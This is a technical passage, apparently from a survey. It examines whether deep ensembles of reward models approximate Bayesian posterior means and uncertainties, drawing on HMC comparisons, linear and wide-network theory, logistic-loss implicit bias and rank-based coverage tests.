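Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a hypothesis about where the class lies. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging starts near the equal vote, but as data accumulate it shifts its weight to whichever circle fits slightly better, and its accuracy falls. This happens even if the error rates are as close as 20% and 19.99%. The equal vote is more accurate because it can express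 a rule that no single circle can. A Bayesian could find that rule too, by putting the prior on combinations of circles instead of on individual circles.

If deep ensembles work like the vote, their good results are not evidence that they approximate a posterior. Wilson and Izmailov answer that every member of a deep ensemble has the same architecture and is trained to be the best single explanation of the data. As data accumulate, the posterior collapses onto one hypothesis, and they expect the members to do the same.

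That answer assumes that all the training runs converge to the same function. If a run gets stuck in a slightly worse basin, Bayes' rule drives its weight toward zero as data accumulate, while the ensemble still gives it weight 1/M. In this respect the ensemble resembles Minka's vote. How much this matters depends on how much the members' functions still differ with the data a developer has, and a reward model trained on limited comparisons is far from the limit in which they all converge to one function.

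Some of the benefit of averaging requires no posterior. As *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* explains, the usual losses are convex, so the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' losses. If two members give the judge's choice probabilities of 90% and 50%, their log losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. The averaged probability, 70%, has a loss of 0.36. Because the inequality holds for any collection of networks, we can't test the closeness claim by accuracy alone and have to compare an ensemble with a posterior directly.

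### The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The main evidence of this kind comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which ran HMC on image classifiers at a scale nobody had tried before. The network was a 20-layer ResNet-20, and the data were 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper replaced batch normalization, which makes the predictions for different images depend on one another, and omitted data augmentation (random cropping and flipping), because both would have made the definition of the likelihood unclear. The prior on each weight was a Gaussian with variance 1/5.

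They ran three HMC chains on 512 specialized processors, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for 720 networks in all. The computation equaled more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. The researchers then compared the resulting average with cheaper methods, including a deep ensemble of 50 networks, on two measures. Agreement is the share of test images on which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation compares the probabilities themselves:

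total variation = average over images of ½ Σ |p_HMC(class) − p_method(class)|,

where the sum runs over the ten classes. If HMC gives two classes 70% and 30% and the other method gives them 60% and 40%, the total variation for that image is 0.1. The researchers also applied both measures to CIFAR-10-C, in which 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, degrade the test images.

| Method compared with HMC | Agreement, clean images | Total variation, clean | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted |
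|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC itself (one chain against the other two) | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent bell curve for each weight. Stochastic-gradient samplers are related to HMC but take less computation, using a small batch of data at each step. The ensemble is clearly closer to HMC than the variational method is, as Wilson and Izmailov had predicted, and about as close as the samplers. On clean images, the ensemble's total variation from HMC is 0.115, slightly worse than the 0.110 and 0.109 of two of those samplers, although the paper's discussion reports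 the ensemble as better.

The match is moderate in absolute terms. On total variation, the ensemble closes about 65% of the gap between a single network's agreement with HMC and HMC's agreement with itself on clean images, and about 57% on corrupted ones. The researchers describe the agreement with HMC as fairly low for all the methods that use less compute, especially under corruption. The 91.5% agreement also makes the match look closer than it is. HMC classified 89.6% of the clean images correctly and the ensemble 88.5%, so both must have been right on at least 78% of them, and they would have agreed on those images whatever their relation to the posterior.

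The ensemble's predictions were also consistently more confident than HMC's, while the stochastic-gradient samplers came closer to HMC's confidence.

HMC may not be a fully reliable reference either. When the researchers compared separate chains, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between chains, but some individual weights clearly failed it, so the chains were exploring different parts of weight space. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the published samples on unusual inputs. All three chains picked the same class for 90% of the clean test images, but for less than 60% under some corruptions. To see how much of this disagreement was chance, the researchers built artificial chains by resampling the first one, and these agreed more than 94% of the time on every dataset. The real chains had therefore each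 missed part of the posterior, and further chains would probably have found new predictions. If so, the true Bayesian average for corrupted images could be nearer to the ensemble's or further from it than the table suggests.

A closer approximation to the posterior did not always predict better. HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on clean images, but on corrupted images its accuracy was only 70.9%, against 77.0% for the ensemble and 71.0% for a single network. If the posterior under a standard prior also does badly on the unusual responses that optimization produces, approximating it more closely may give worse reward estimates. These results suggest that a Gaussian prior on each weight may not be the prior the guarantee requires.

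Jordahn and colleagues tested whether ensembles improve when they include the posterior's width around each peak, which a plain ensemble ignores. They trained networks on image, text and molecule datasets, 30 times for each pairing of network and data, and fitted three kinds of local posterior around every trained solution. With two to five members, the local posteriors often improved predictions. With 10 or 20 members, the plain ensembles predicted ordinary test data as well or better in almost every case. The ensembles with local posteriors remained slightly better at flagging unfamiliar inputs, but usually did somewhat worse on ordinary ones. Shrinking the local posteriors back toward points nearly always improved predictions on the two image datasets where the researchers tried it.

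Jordahn and colleagues suggest several explanations, including crude local approximations, a poor prior and members tuned separately instead of together. HMC's advantage on clean images makes the first plausible. Whatever the cause, a change meant to bring the ensembles nearer to the posterior made large ones predict worse, which is a reason not to infer closeness to the posterior from performance.

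### A prior that makes the average exact

The learned-prior claim avoids approximation altogether, but some prior satisfies it for any ensemble, so the existence of such a prior gives no information about the ensemble. Given M networks of any quality, we can assign each a prior probability inversely proportional to its likelihood. Prior times likelihood is then the same for every network, so each has posterior weight 1/M and the plain average is exactly the posterior mean.

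Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove the stronger claim that the ensemble's prior is one that empirical Bayes would choose. Empirical Bayes is a recognized procedure that learns the prior from the data by maximizing the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

Their proof starts from a simple observation. Suppose the prior π puts all its probability on weights that have the same likelihood c. Then

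π(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) p(D | θ) = c π(θ).

Every hypothesis under consideration explains the data equally well, so the constant c cancels in normalization and the posterior equals the prior.

The main step concerns the evidence lower bound, which variational methods maximize. For an approximate posterior q and a prior π, it is

ELBO(q, π) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ π).

If the prior π and the approximate posterior q can be any distributions, the bound is highest exactly when they are the same distribution, with all its probability on the maximum-likelihood weights. The first term is an average of log likelihoods, so it reaches its maximum, the highest log likelihood, only when q puts all its probability on those weights. The second term subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when π equals q.

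An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is such a distribution. By the opening observation, it is also its own posterior, so its average is exactly the Bayesian average. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no conflict with Wild and colleagues' result, because that result concerns a prior fixed in advance.

The theorem assumes that the maximum exists and that every member reaches it. Reward models can violate both assumptions. If a network ranks every compared pair as the judges did, doubling all its scores lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so there is no maximum unless something bounds the weights. Training runs also end with slightly different losses. If the total log losses of two members are 1,000 and 1,003, equal prior weights become posterior weights of about 95% and 5%.

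Even if we grant both assumptions, this prior can't support the guarantee. It gives probability zero to every reward function except the M trained networks, which almost certainly don't include the true one. The theorem shows only that the ensemble mean would be right on average if the true reward were one of the M networks, each with equal probability.

The same reasoning would also justify too many reward estimates. Suppose two developers train ensembles on the same comparisons with different random starts, and the ensemble means for some response are 2 and 4. Each mean is an exact posterior mean under its own learned prior, yet they can't both be the expected true reward. The theorem even covers M = 1, since a single network at the maximum likelihood is an exact posterior mean under a prior that puts all its probability on that network. Gao and colleagues optimized against single networks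 and saw gold reward rise and then fall.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues don't claim any such guarantee. They aim to connect ensembles formally with Bayesian networks, and they acknowledge that one could call these priors too strong because they "trivialize Bayesian inference". They also note that infinitely many priors maximize the evidence equally well, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them gives the best uncertainty estimates.

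A prior learned from data can still give probability to values that nobody has seen, as the prior in Smith and Winkler's hierarchical models does. But the ensemble's prior, which is learned from a single dataset without restricting the prior's form, gives probability only to what training has already produced.

### What each claim would give a reward modeler

If the sampling claim held, the ensemble mean would be an unbiased estimate of the posterior-mean reward r̄ for any response fixed in advance. Its standard error would be the posterior standard deviation divided by √M, so a developer could bring it closer to r̄ by adding as many members as compute allowed. The members' spread would also estimate the posterior's spread.

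The closeness claim would be enough for choosing responses, even if the members were not posterior samples, provided that the ensemble's average scores were close to r̄, including at the responses that optimization finds. The learned-prior claim would let the developer call the average Bayesian without showing that it is close to a sensible posterior mean anywhere.

Closeness is therefore the claim worth testing, and the HMC comparison tested it on class labels and probabilities. Agreement on either is little evidence of agreement on the mean of an unbounded score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward lead of 5 gives a preference probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Two reward models with those leads would agree on the label, and the total variation distance between their predicted probabilities would be below 0.01, even though one lead is twice the other.

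The example with a single weight and one comparison shows how much the measures can differ. The table gives the results for the original prior and for one twice as wide.

| Prior standard deviation | Lead, ensemble mean | Lead, posterior mean | Probability, ensemble | Probability, Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.29 | 3.76 | 91% | 85% |
| 10 | 3.36 | 7.85 | 97% | 92% |

The ensemble and the posterior always rank A as better. The ensemble's probabilities are overconfident by 5 or 6 percentage points, but its scores understate A's lead, by more than half under the wider prior. Correcting its probabilities toward the Bayesian average would therefore move its scores further from the posterior mean.

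Doubling the width of the prior moves the Bayesian probability by only 7 percentage points but doubles the posterior-mean lead. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that classifiers were similarly insensitive to prior width, and suggests that a wider prior stops mattering once the predicted probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. Reward scores have no such bounds, so a wider prior can still change them. A direct test for reward models would compare the ensemble's mean score differences with those of a reference posterior, on responses that an optimizer had selected for high scores.

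## Work out what distribution random initializations sample

The members of a deep ensemble are random draws from some distribution over functions. The developer chooses the distribution of the starting weights, and training turns each draw of weights into a finished network. The sampling claim is true if the finished networks follow the posterior. For a few simple models, we can work out the distribution of the finished networks exactly and compare it with the posterior.

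### A linear model with more weights than data

A linear model with weights w predicts xᵀw for an input x. Suppose it has d weights but only n training examples, with n smaller than d. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, and assume that the labels contain no noise, so that some true weight vector fits them all. Infinitely many other weight vectors fit them too. Gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Xw − y‖² moves the weights in the direction

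−Xᵀ(Xw − y),

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training therefore never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to every training input. The matrix P_N = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X picks out that part, and a run that starts from w₀ ends at

w_final = P_N w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The first term is left over from the start, and the second comes from the data. Let each starting weight come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the initialization scale. The first term then averages zero, so the members' predictions at a new input x have

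mean = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y and variance = α²‖P_N x‖².

Now take a Bayesian whose prior for each weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the prior scale. Noise-free data fix the weights in the directions that the training inputs cover and say nothing about the other directions, where the posterior is still the prior. The posterior predictions have

mean = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y and variance = τ²‖P_N x‖².

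Young (2026) proves this result in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* and highlights the mismatch in the variances. They agree only if α = τ. Otherwise the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. The prior scale represents a belief about the true weights, whereas developers usually choose the initialization scale to make training run smoothly. The means, however, agree for every α and τ.

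The smallest case has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 0) and label 1. Training sets the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its starting value. For the new input (1, 1), each member predicts 1 plus the starting value of its second weight, so with α = 0.1 the predictions have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. With τ = 1, the posterior has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1, ten times the ensemble's.

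Young checked the variance formula by training 256-member ensembles on a model with 60 weights and 20 examples, over a roughly 300-fold range of α. The median relative error was 1.9%. A variance estimated from 256 draws is typically off by more than that, so the formula fits about as well as this test could show. The ensemble's variance matched the true posterior variance only where α equaled τ.

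So in this model the sampling claim is generally false, but the ensemble mean is still a posterior mean, and the guarantee would apply to optimizing it. A single network that starts with all its weights at zero ends at exactly the same mean. An ensemble of M random starts only approaches it, with an error of standard deviation α‖P_N x‖/√M, which is 0.045 for five members in the smallest case. At the input (0, 100), which the data don't constrain, the posterior mean is 0, but the average of five members has a standard deviation of about 4.5. An optimizer free to produce such inputs would end up maximizing this error. Shrinking α makes the mean more accurate but also shrinks the spread between members toward zero.

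### Noise in the labels

The two means agreed because the labels were noise-free, but human judgments are noisy. Suppose the label in the smallest case has noise with variance 1. By the shrinkage formula for bell curves, the posterior mean of the first weight is then half the label, or 0.5. Gradient descent still fits the label exactly, so every member predicts about 1, and so does their average. The ensemble mean is therefore the raw estimate that is subject to the optimizer's curse, and adding members doesn't shrink it.

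Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, give a formula for what averaging can and can't remove. They separate procedural variability, which comes from the random start and the order of the data, from data variability, which comes from having this dataset instead of another. Over repeated datasets,

variance of the ensemble mean = data variability + (procedural variability) / M.

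Huang and colleagues have since replaced this draft with a version that needs weaker assumptions, but the formula is the law of total variance. In the smallest case with noise, data variability is 1 and procedural variability is 0.01. One network has a variance of 1.01, and the average of five has a variance of 1.002. The members differ by about 0.1, while the noise in their shared label shifts them all by about 1 in the same direction.

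A penalty on large weights can correct the ensemble's mean. If the developer adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the squared error and sets λ to the noise variance divided by the prior variance, the minimum is the posterior mean, because the posterior is Gaussian and so peaks at its mean. Training reaches this minimum from every initialization, so one network is again enough and an ensemble has no spread.

### Random features and very wide networks

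Neural networks are not linear in their weights, but two kinds of model are close enough to linear that we can solve them. The first is a random-feature model, a network that keeps its hidden layer at its random initial values and trains only the last layer. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) proves that when each ensemble member has its own random features, and more features than there are training examples, the average prediction of infinitely many members equals that of a single infinitely wide model at every input. The proof requires that the features not take extreme values too often, but unlike earlier proofs, it doesn't require them to follow a normal distribution.

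The infinitely wide model predicts

k(x, X) K⁻¹ y,

where k(x, x′) measures how similarly the random features respond to two inputs, k(x, X) lists this for the new input and each training input, and K holds it for every pair of training inputs. The same expression is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. As in the linear model, the ensemble mean is a posterior mean, and so is the output of one sufficiently large network.

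Since the members average out to the infinitely wide model, their variance is the expected squared difference between a member and that model. Dern and colleagues conclude that this variance measures how much the prediction would change if the developer made the network bigger. If the features follow a bell curve, the variance is proportional to the Gaussian process's posterior variance divided by D − N − 1, where D is the number of features per member and N is the number of examples. With six examples, widening the members from 200 to 400 features then halves the ensemble's variance but doesn't change the posterior variance. With the ReLU features that real networks commonly use, the two variances aren't proportional, and they had visibly different shapes in a test with six examples.

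If reward models behave like these random-feature models, averaging several of them protects against overoptimization no better than training one larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave higher gold scores, but the gold score still rose and then fell as optimization continued. Evidence from finite models also supports the equivalence between ensembles and single larger models. Dern and colleagues compared ensembles of ordinary three-layer networks with single large networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices, and test error depended on the total number of parameters in almost the same way for both. They also proved that, with a small penalty on the weights, the difference between the infinite ensemble and the single wide model is at most proportional to the penalty. The equivalence does not hold when the members have fewer features than examples,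 so it might not apply to a small reward head trained on a very large set of comparisons.

The second solvable kind is an ordinary network in the limit of infinite width, with all its layers learning. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that each weight then moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model around its start. Two functions describe it. One, written 𝒦(x, x′), is the covariance of the network's outputs at two inputs before training, over random starts. The other, Θ(x, x′), says how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x, and goes by the name of neural tangent kernel. With squared error and training to the end, a network that starts as the function f₀ finishes as

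f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Because f₀ averages to zero over random initializations, the ensemble mean is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y. This is again a Gaussian-process posterior mean, now with Θ as the prior covariance.

The members would be samples from that posterior only if the covariance of f₀ were Θ or a multiple of it, but the covariance is 𝒦. In the linear model, 𝒦 is α² times Θ, so choosing α = τ was enough to fix the variance. In a network with nonlinear hidden layers, Θ has an additional part from the weights below the last layer, and no choice of scale makes 𝒦 and Θ match. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent "does not generate samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model".

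*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) shows that wide standard deep ensembles have no posterior interpretation. The ensemble's mean equals that of the posterior with prior Θ when the labels are noise-free, but its variance is never larger than that posterior's and is generally smaller. In a test with 20 training points in two clusters and hidden layers 512 units wide, the standard ensemble was overconfident away from the data. This paper and *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) both use the infinite-width limit to design modified training that does produce posterior samples.

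Lee and colleagues found close agreement between this theory and networks of practical size. But in the limit a network keeps its initial features, while deep networks are useful in large part because they learn new ones. The theory also makes the mean look safer than it is, because a linearized model with squared error has no separate minima where different ensemble members could end up.

### Several minima

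Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, proved how often training reaches each of several minima, for members that follow the gradient downhill without noise:

probability of ending at a minimum = probability of starting in its basin.

A posterior sampler would instead land in each basin in proportion to the total posterior probability inside it, as *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out. The two rules are largely unrelated, since a basin that is easy to fall into can still explain the data poorly or have a narrow floor that holds little probability.

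The rules give different results for a model with a single weight whose loss has minima at −1 and +1, with a ridge between them at 0. Suppose the prior is flat over this region and the valleys have the same shape, but the total log loss is 2.2 lower throughout the left one. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the left valley has 90% of the posterior probability and the right valley 10%. Starting weights drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 fall on each side half the time, so half the ensemble members finish in each valley.

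These are the shares from the earlier two-basin example, where a response (A) worth 1 under one solution and 5 under the other had a posterior mean of 1.4 and an ensemble mean approaching 3. A second response (B) worth 2 under both solutions would be the better choice, but an optimizer of the ensemble mean would pick A. If the developer moves the center of the starting distribution from 0 to 0.5, the data, prior and posterior stay the same, but about 69% of the members finish in the right-hand basin and the ensemble mean for A rises to about 3.8.

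The theorem assumes that the minima are separate and countable, but in real networks they usually form connected regions. Wild and colleagues say that the result would still depend on the starting distribution, and they conclude that the deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

Some evidence suggests that the shares are less arbitrary than in the example. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated how often stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, arrives at a given function that fits the training data, and compared this with the function's posterior probability, estimated with Gaussian processes. Across a range of architectures and datasets, the posterior probability was the main determinant of how often training found the function, and more probable functions tended to be found more often. But the two still differed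 in ways that depended on settings such as the batch size and learning rate, and a match "to first order" could still mean a share of 50% in place of 90%.

Wild and colleagues built two sounder samplers and compared them with a plain deep ensemble. The first adds random noise to each training step, which makes its members follow the posterior if training runs long enough. The second also makes the members repel one another, and it converges to a different but well-defined distribution. They scored each method on eight standard regression datasets by the log probability it gave to held-out labels. The plain ensemble had the best average on three datasets, the noisy version on three and the repelling version on two.

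Their explanation is that a handful of members can't represent thousands of minima. They ran 20 members of each kind on a loss with 2,000 minima, from identical starts. Sixteen of the 20 ended up alone in their minimum, and the three methods put their members in nearly the same places. The noise moved members around within a valley but not out of it. This result mostly shows that the alternatives hadn't reached the distributions they are proved to reach, and so still depended on the start as the plain ensemble does, though it is sometimes read as a defense of the plain ensemble. Even perfect sampling wouldn't help much with so few members. Five exact draws from the posterior in the two-valley example would miss the 10% valley 59% of the time.

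### When every member learns the average

Young's second theorem covers amortized predictors, which learn from many simulated datasets to predict the next label from whatever dataset they receive. With log loss and enough training, the best such predictor is unique and outputs the Bayesian model average. Every ensemble member converges to it, so the ensemble's spread disappears, however uncertain the answer is.

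In Young's example, a hidden coin flip decides whether the label at a new kind of input is 1 with probability 90% or 10%. The data come only from another kind of input and carry no information about the coin. Half the samples from the posterior would predict 90% and half would predict 10%, but trained ensemble members all predict 50%. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty subtracts the members' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction, and its true value here is 0.368. For ensembles of eight small networks, it fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

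This failure affects the spread. The mean is exactly right for probabilities, but it need not be for rewards. In the earlier medical example, a predictor that has learned the Bayesian average of 60% implies a score lead of 0.41, whereas the posterior-mean lead is 0.92. *Supervised Reward Inference* avoids this mismatch by training on the rewards themselves.

A reward-model ensemble trained once on one set of comparisons is not in this regime. Young thinks the closest match to such an ensemble is the linear model, where many solutions fit the data, and expects ensembles in practice to fall somewhere between the two cases.

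### What changes for a reward model

Reward models use a different loss from the solvable cases. Suppose a reward model computes a list of features φ(x, y) for a response and scores it as wᵀφ(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each comparison then depends only on the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses, so training is logistic regression on those differences. If some w ranks every pair as the judges did, the comparisons are called separable. This is almost certain when there are more features than comparisons.

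For separable data there is no best w, since larger scores always lower the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes instead. From any start, after a training time t (the number of steps, for a fixed step size), the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every chosen response a lead of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The start affects only the remainder, so all members end up pointing in the same direction, while their scores keep growing with the logarithm of the training time.

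We can compare this with the smallest case from earlier. There is now one comparison, with a feature difference of (1, 0), and we want to find the score lead in a new pair whose features differ by (1, 1). Training time is the step size times the number of steps. The first weight starts near zero, and α = 0.1 and τ = 1 as before.

| What the model learns from | Ensemble mean | Posterior mean | Ensemble standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation |
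|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label, squared error | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Label with noise variance 1, squared error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| One comparison, logistic loss, training time 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| One comparison, logistic loss, training time 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 1.35 |

With logistic loss, the ensemble mean isn't a posterior mean even in a model with two weights. It depends on when the developer stops training, and averaging more members doesn't remove that dependence. The ranking of responses is affected less than the size of the scores, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. But ŵ depends only on the comparisons with the smallest leads, whereas the posterior mean averages over every w that could explain the judges' choices, so with realistic data the rankings can differ too.

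In practice, the effect is milder in some ways. Developers stop training long before the limit, and Soudry and colleagues show that convergence is extremely slow. In the table, a thousandfold increase in training time only halves the spread relative to the mean. Soudry and colleagues also note that adaptive optimizers such as Adam can settle on a different direction. When judges contradict one another often enough, the comparisons aren't separable and the scores stay finite.

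A penalty on large weights also keeps the scores finite, but it gives a linear head exactly one best w, so every member ends up with the same weights. Their shared score comes from the peak of the posterior, which for logistic loss differs from its mean, as the one-weight example in the last section showed. *RewardUQ* avoids this by penalizing each head for moving away from its own starting weights instead of from zero. This keeps the heads different, by an amount the developer sets through α and the penalty's strength.

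The other difference is that the theory so far gives every weight a random start, while reward models start from a pretrained language model. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), each member is a copy of the same pretrained network with a new random final layer. Each member then trains all its weights on its own random half of the data. By Wild and colleagues' theorem, the members would explore different basins only if the small differences in the last layer or the data happened to push them across a ridge. Wilson and Izmailov's case for deep ensembles, that random starts find different basins, is therefore weaker for reward models than for networks trained from scratch.

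Starting every member from the same pretrained network also shifts the ensemble mean. If the starting weights of the linear model are centered on a vector m instead of zero, the ensemble mean is the posterior mean for a prior centered on m. Every member keeps the pretrained network's errors in directions that the comparisons don't cover, so the average keeps them too.

Many ensembles go further and freeze the pretrained network, training only small heads on top. This ought to be the best case for the sampling claim, since Lee and colleagues note that when only the last layer learns, with squared error and noise-free labels, training from random starts does yield exact posterior samples in the infinite-width limit. Reward models lose that property through their logistic loss and noisy judges. And when the heads are linear, the ensemble mean is itself just one linear head, because averaging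 the scores gives the same result as averaging the weights:

(1/M) Σ w_mᵀφ(x, y) = w̄ᵀφ(x, y).

Optimizing against the mean of twenty such heads is the same as optimizing against a single reward model the size of one member. The posterior-mean reward of a linear model is also a single head, so this isn't a defect in itself, but nothing in the training recipe makes w̄ the posterior-mean head.

Reports on how much such members disagree seem to conflict. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) says that heads on a frozen image network probably converge to similar solutions, and *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) treats this convergence as a failure that needs a special training objective. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates from reward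 models trained as small, randomly initialized add-on matrices, and suggests that a lack of diversity may be the cause. But *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models with the same data and settings gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measured large disagreements even among linear heads on a shared network. The median variance among ten heads was above 3.81 on every dataset. The heads also disagreed about the difference in score between two responses, so they weren't just adding different constants to every score. A second ensemble of the same design, with 20 heads of 2,048 weights each, ranked only 58.6% of held-out pairs correctly. Its average log loss per head was about 0.68, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50%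 on every pair, so its heads had learned little and still mostly reflected their random initializations.

The linear formula accounts for both kinds of report. The heads agree except where neither the comparisons nor a penalty determines the weights, and there they keep the differences from their initialization. A developer can check whether initialization contributes to the spread among the heads by retraining them with a larger initialization scale. The posterior doesn't depend on that scale, so if the spread grows with it, the spread comes at least partly from the random initializations.

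## Test whether the ensemble's spread covers the truth

Random starts make the members of a reward-model ensemble disagree, but not necessarily by the right amount. If five members score a response between 2.0 and 2.2 while its true reward is 0, a developer who reads the narrow range as a sign of accuracy will trust a bad score. Coverage, which measures this problem, is how often an interval built to contain the truth with a stated probability does contain it.

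### Frequentist and Bayesian coverage

A frequentist 90% interval contains the true value in 90% of repeated datasets, whatever that value is. A Bayesian 90% interval contains 90% of the posterior probability, and it is calibrated if it contains the true value 90% of the time when true values are drawn from the prior.

The two kinds of coverage can differ a good deal. In the earlier example with 100 responses, where true rewards and errors both have a variance of 1, the posterior centers on half the score and its 90% interval extends 1.16 to either side. Over all responses, 90% of these intervals contain the true reward, but coverage is 98% for responses whose true reward is 0, 63% for those at 2, and only 25% for those at 3. A frequentist would reject this interval, although it comes from the exact posterior. Bayesian coverage is the relevant kind for the posterior mean, because the posterior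 mean's guarantee is also an average over the prior.

A developer can correct an ensemble's frequentist coverage without bringing the ensemble closer to the posterior. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle denies that Bayesian uncertainty comes for free, proposes using held-out labels to choose which quantiles of an ensemble's predictions bound the interval. The resulting intervals contain the target share of labels with high probability, but the ensemble doesn't change.

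### The rank test

If the members were posterior draws, the truth would be statistically indistinguishable from one more member. Sort the M members and the truth together, and the truth is then equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) proves this for any single quantity that depends on the unknown parameters. The truth lies outside the members' range only if it comes first or last, so

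probability that the truth lies inside the range = (M − 1)/(M + 1).

This is 67% for five members, 82% for ten and 90% for twenty. To run the test on a reward model:

1. Choose many pairs of responses, each pair to one prompt, for which the true difference in reward is available.
2. Compute the difference in score under each member. Differences are necessary because each member can add its own constant to all its scores.
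3. Count how many members' differences lie below the true one. This count is the rank, from 0 to M.
4. Plot how often each rank occurs.

Posterior draws would give a flat plot. As *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) explains, a U shape means the computed posterior is too narrow, and a bell shape means it is too wide. A lopsided plot means the members as a group score too high or too low.

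The whole plot matters because the share inside the range can be right even when the members are biased. If the truth lies above all five members 31% of the time and below all five 2% of the time, the share inside is 67%, but the members tend to underestimate the difference. *Generative Modeling* (2025) reports a milder case from a model of Ebola outbreaks, where coverage was near its target but a test of the full rank distribution found significant departures for at least three parameters.

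A flat plot has limits as evidence too. Members drawn from the prior without using any data would produce one, because the truth is another draw from the prior. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that flat plots for individual quantities can hide errors in how those quantities vary together.

The theorem also averages over many truths and many datasets, whereas a developer usually has one of each. In the two-weight linear model from the last section, all the uncertainty is in the second weight. If the true second weight is higher than in all five members, the truth falls outside the ensemble's range for every pair that depends on that weight. Even exact posterior draws would score either 0% or 100% on those pairs for a single dataset, so a thousand pairs may carry much less information than a thousand independent tests. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based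 Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) notes more generally that nobody can run the test for one given dataset, because it would require samples from the unknown posterior. A developer can instead simulate several true reward functions, generate comparisons from each, and train a separate ensemble on each resulting dataset.

### Coverage on ordinary prediction tasks

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, ran the first large study of coverage for deep ensembles and rival methods. They trained 40 networks on each of nine regression datasets and used the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the predictions as the ends of a 95% interval. These intervals contained the observed label 63% of the time on average, ranging from 39% for wine ratings to 92% for the drag on yacht hulls. Gaussian processes covered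 at least 89% of the labels on every dataset.

These numbers measure how often the members' range contains an observed label, which is the underlying function's value plus noise. Members that each output a single number estimate the function and don't represent the noise. Even a perfect 95% interval for the function would contain the label only 83% of the time if the noise variance equaled the function's posterior variance, and only 46% of the time if the noise's standard deviation were three times the posterior's. The regression results therefore show that the members' range is a poor interval for new labels, but they don't show how well it covers the underlying function.

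For classification, Kompa and colleagues took the smallest set of classes whose averaged probabilities added up to at least 95%, and checked whether it contained the right class.

| Images | Coverage, ordinary test images | Coverage, altered images | Average classes in the set, ordinary → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), rotated | 99.8% | 51.6% | 1.0 → 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 99.2% | 91.1% | 1.5 → 2.4 |
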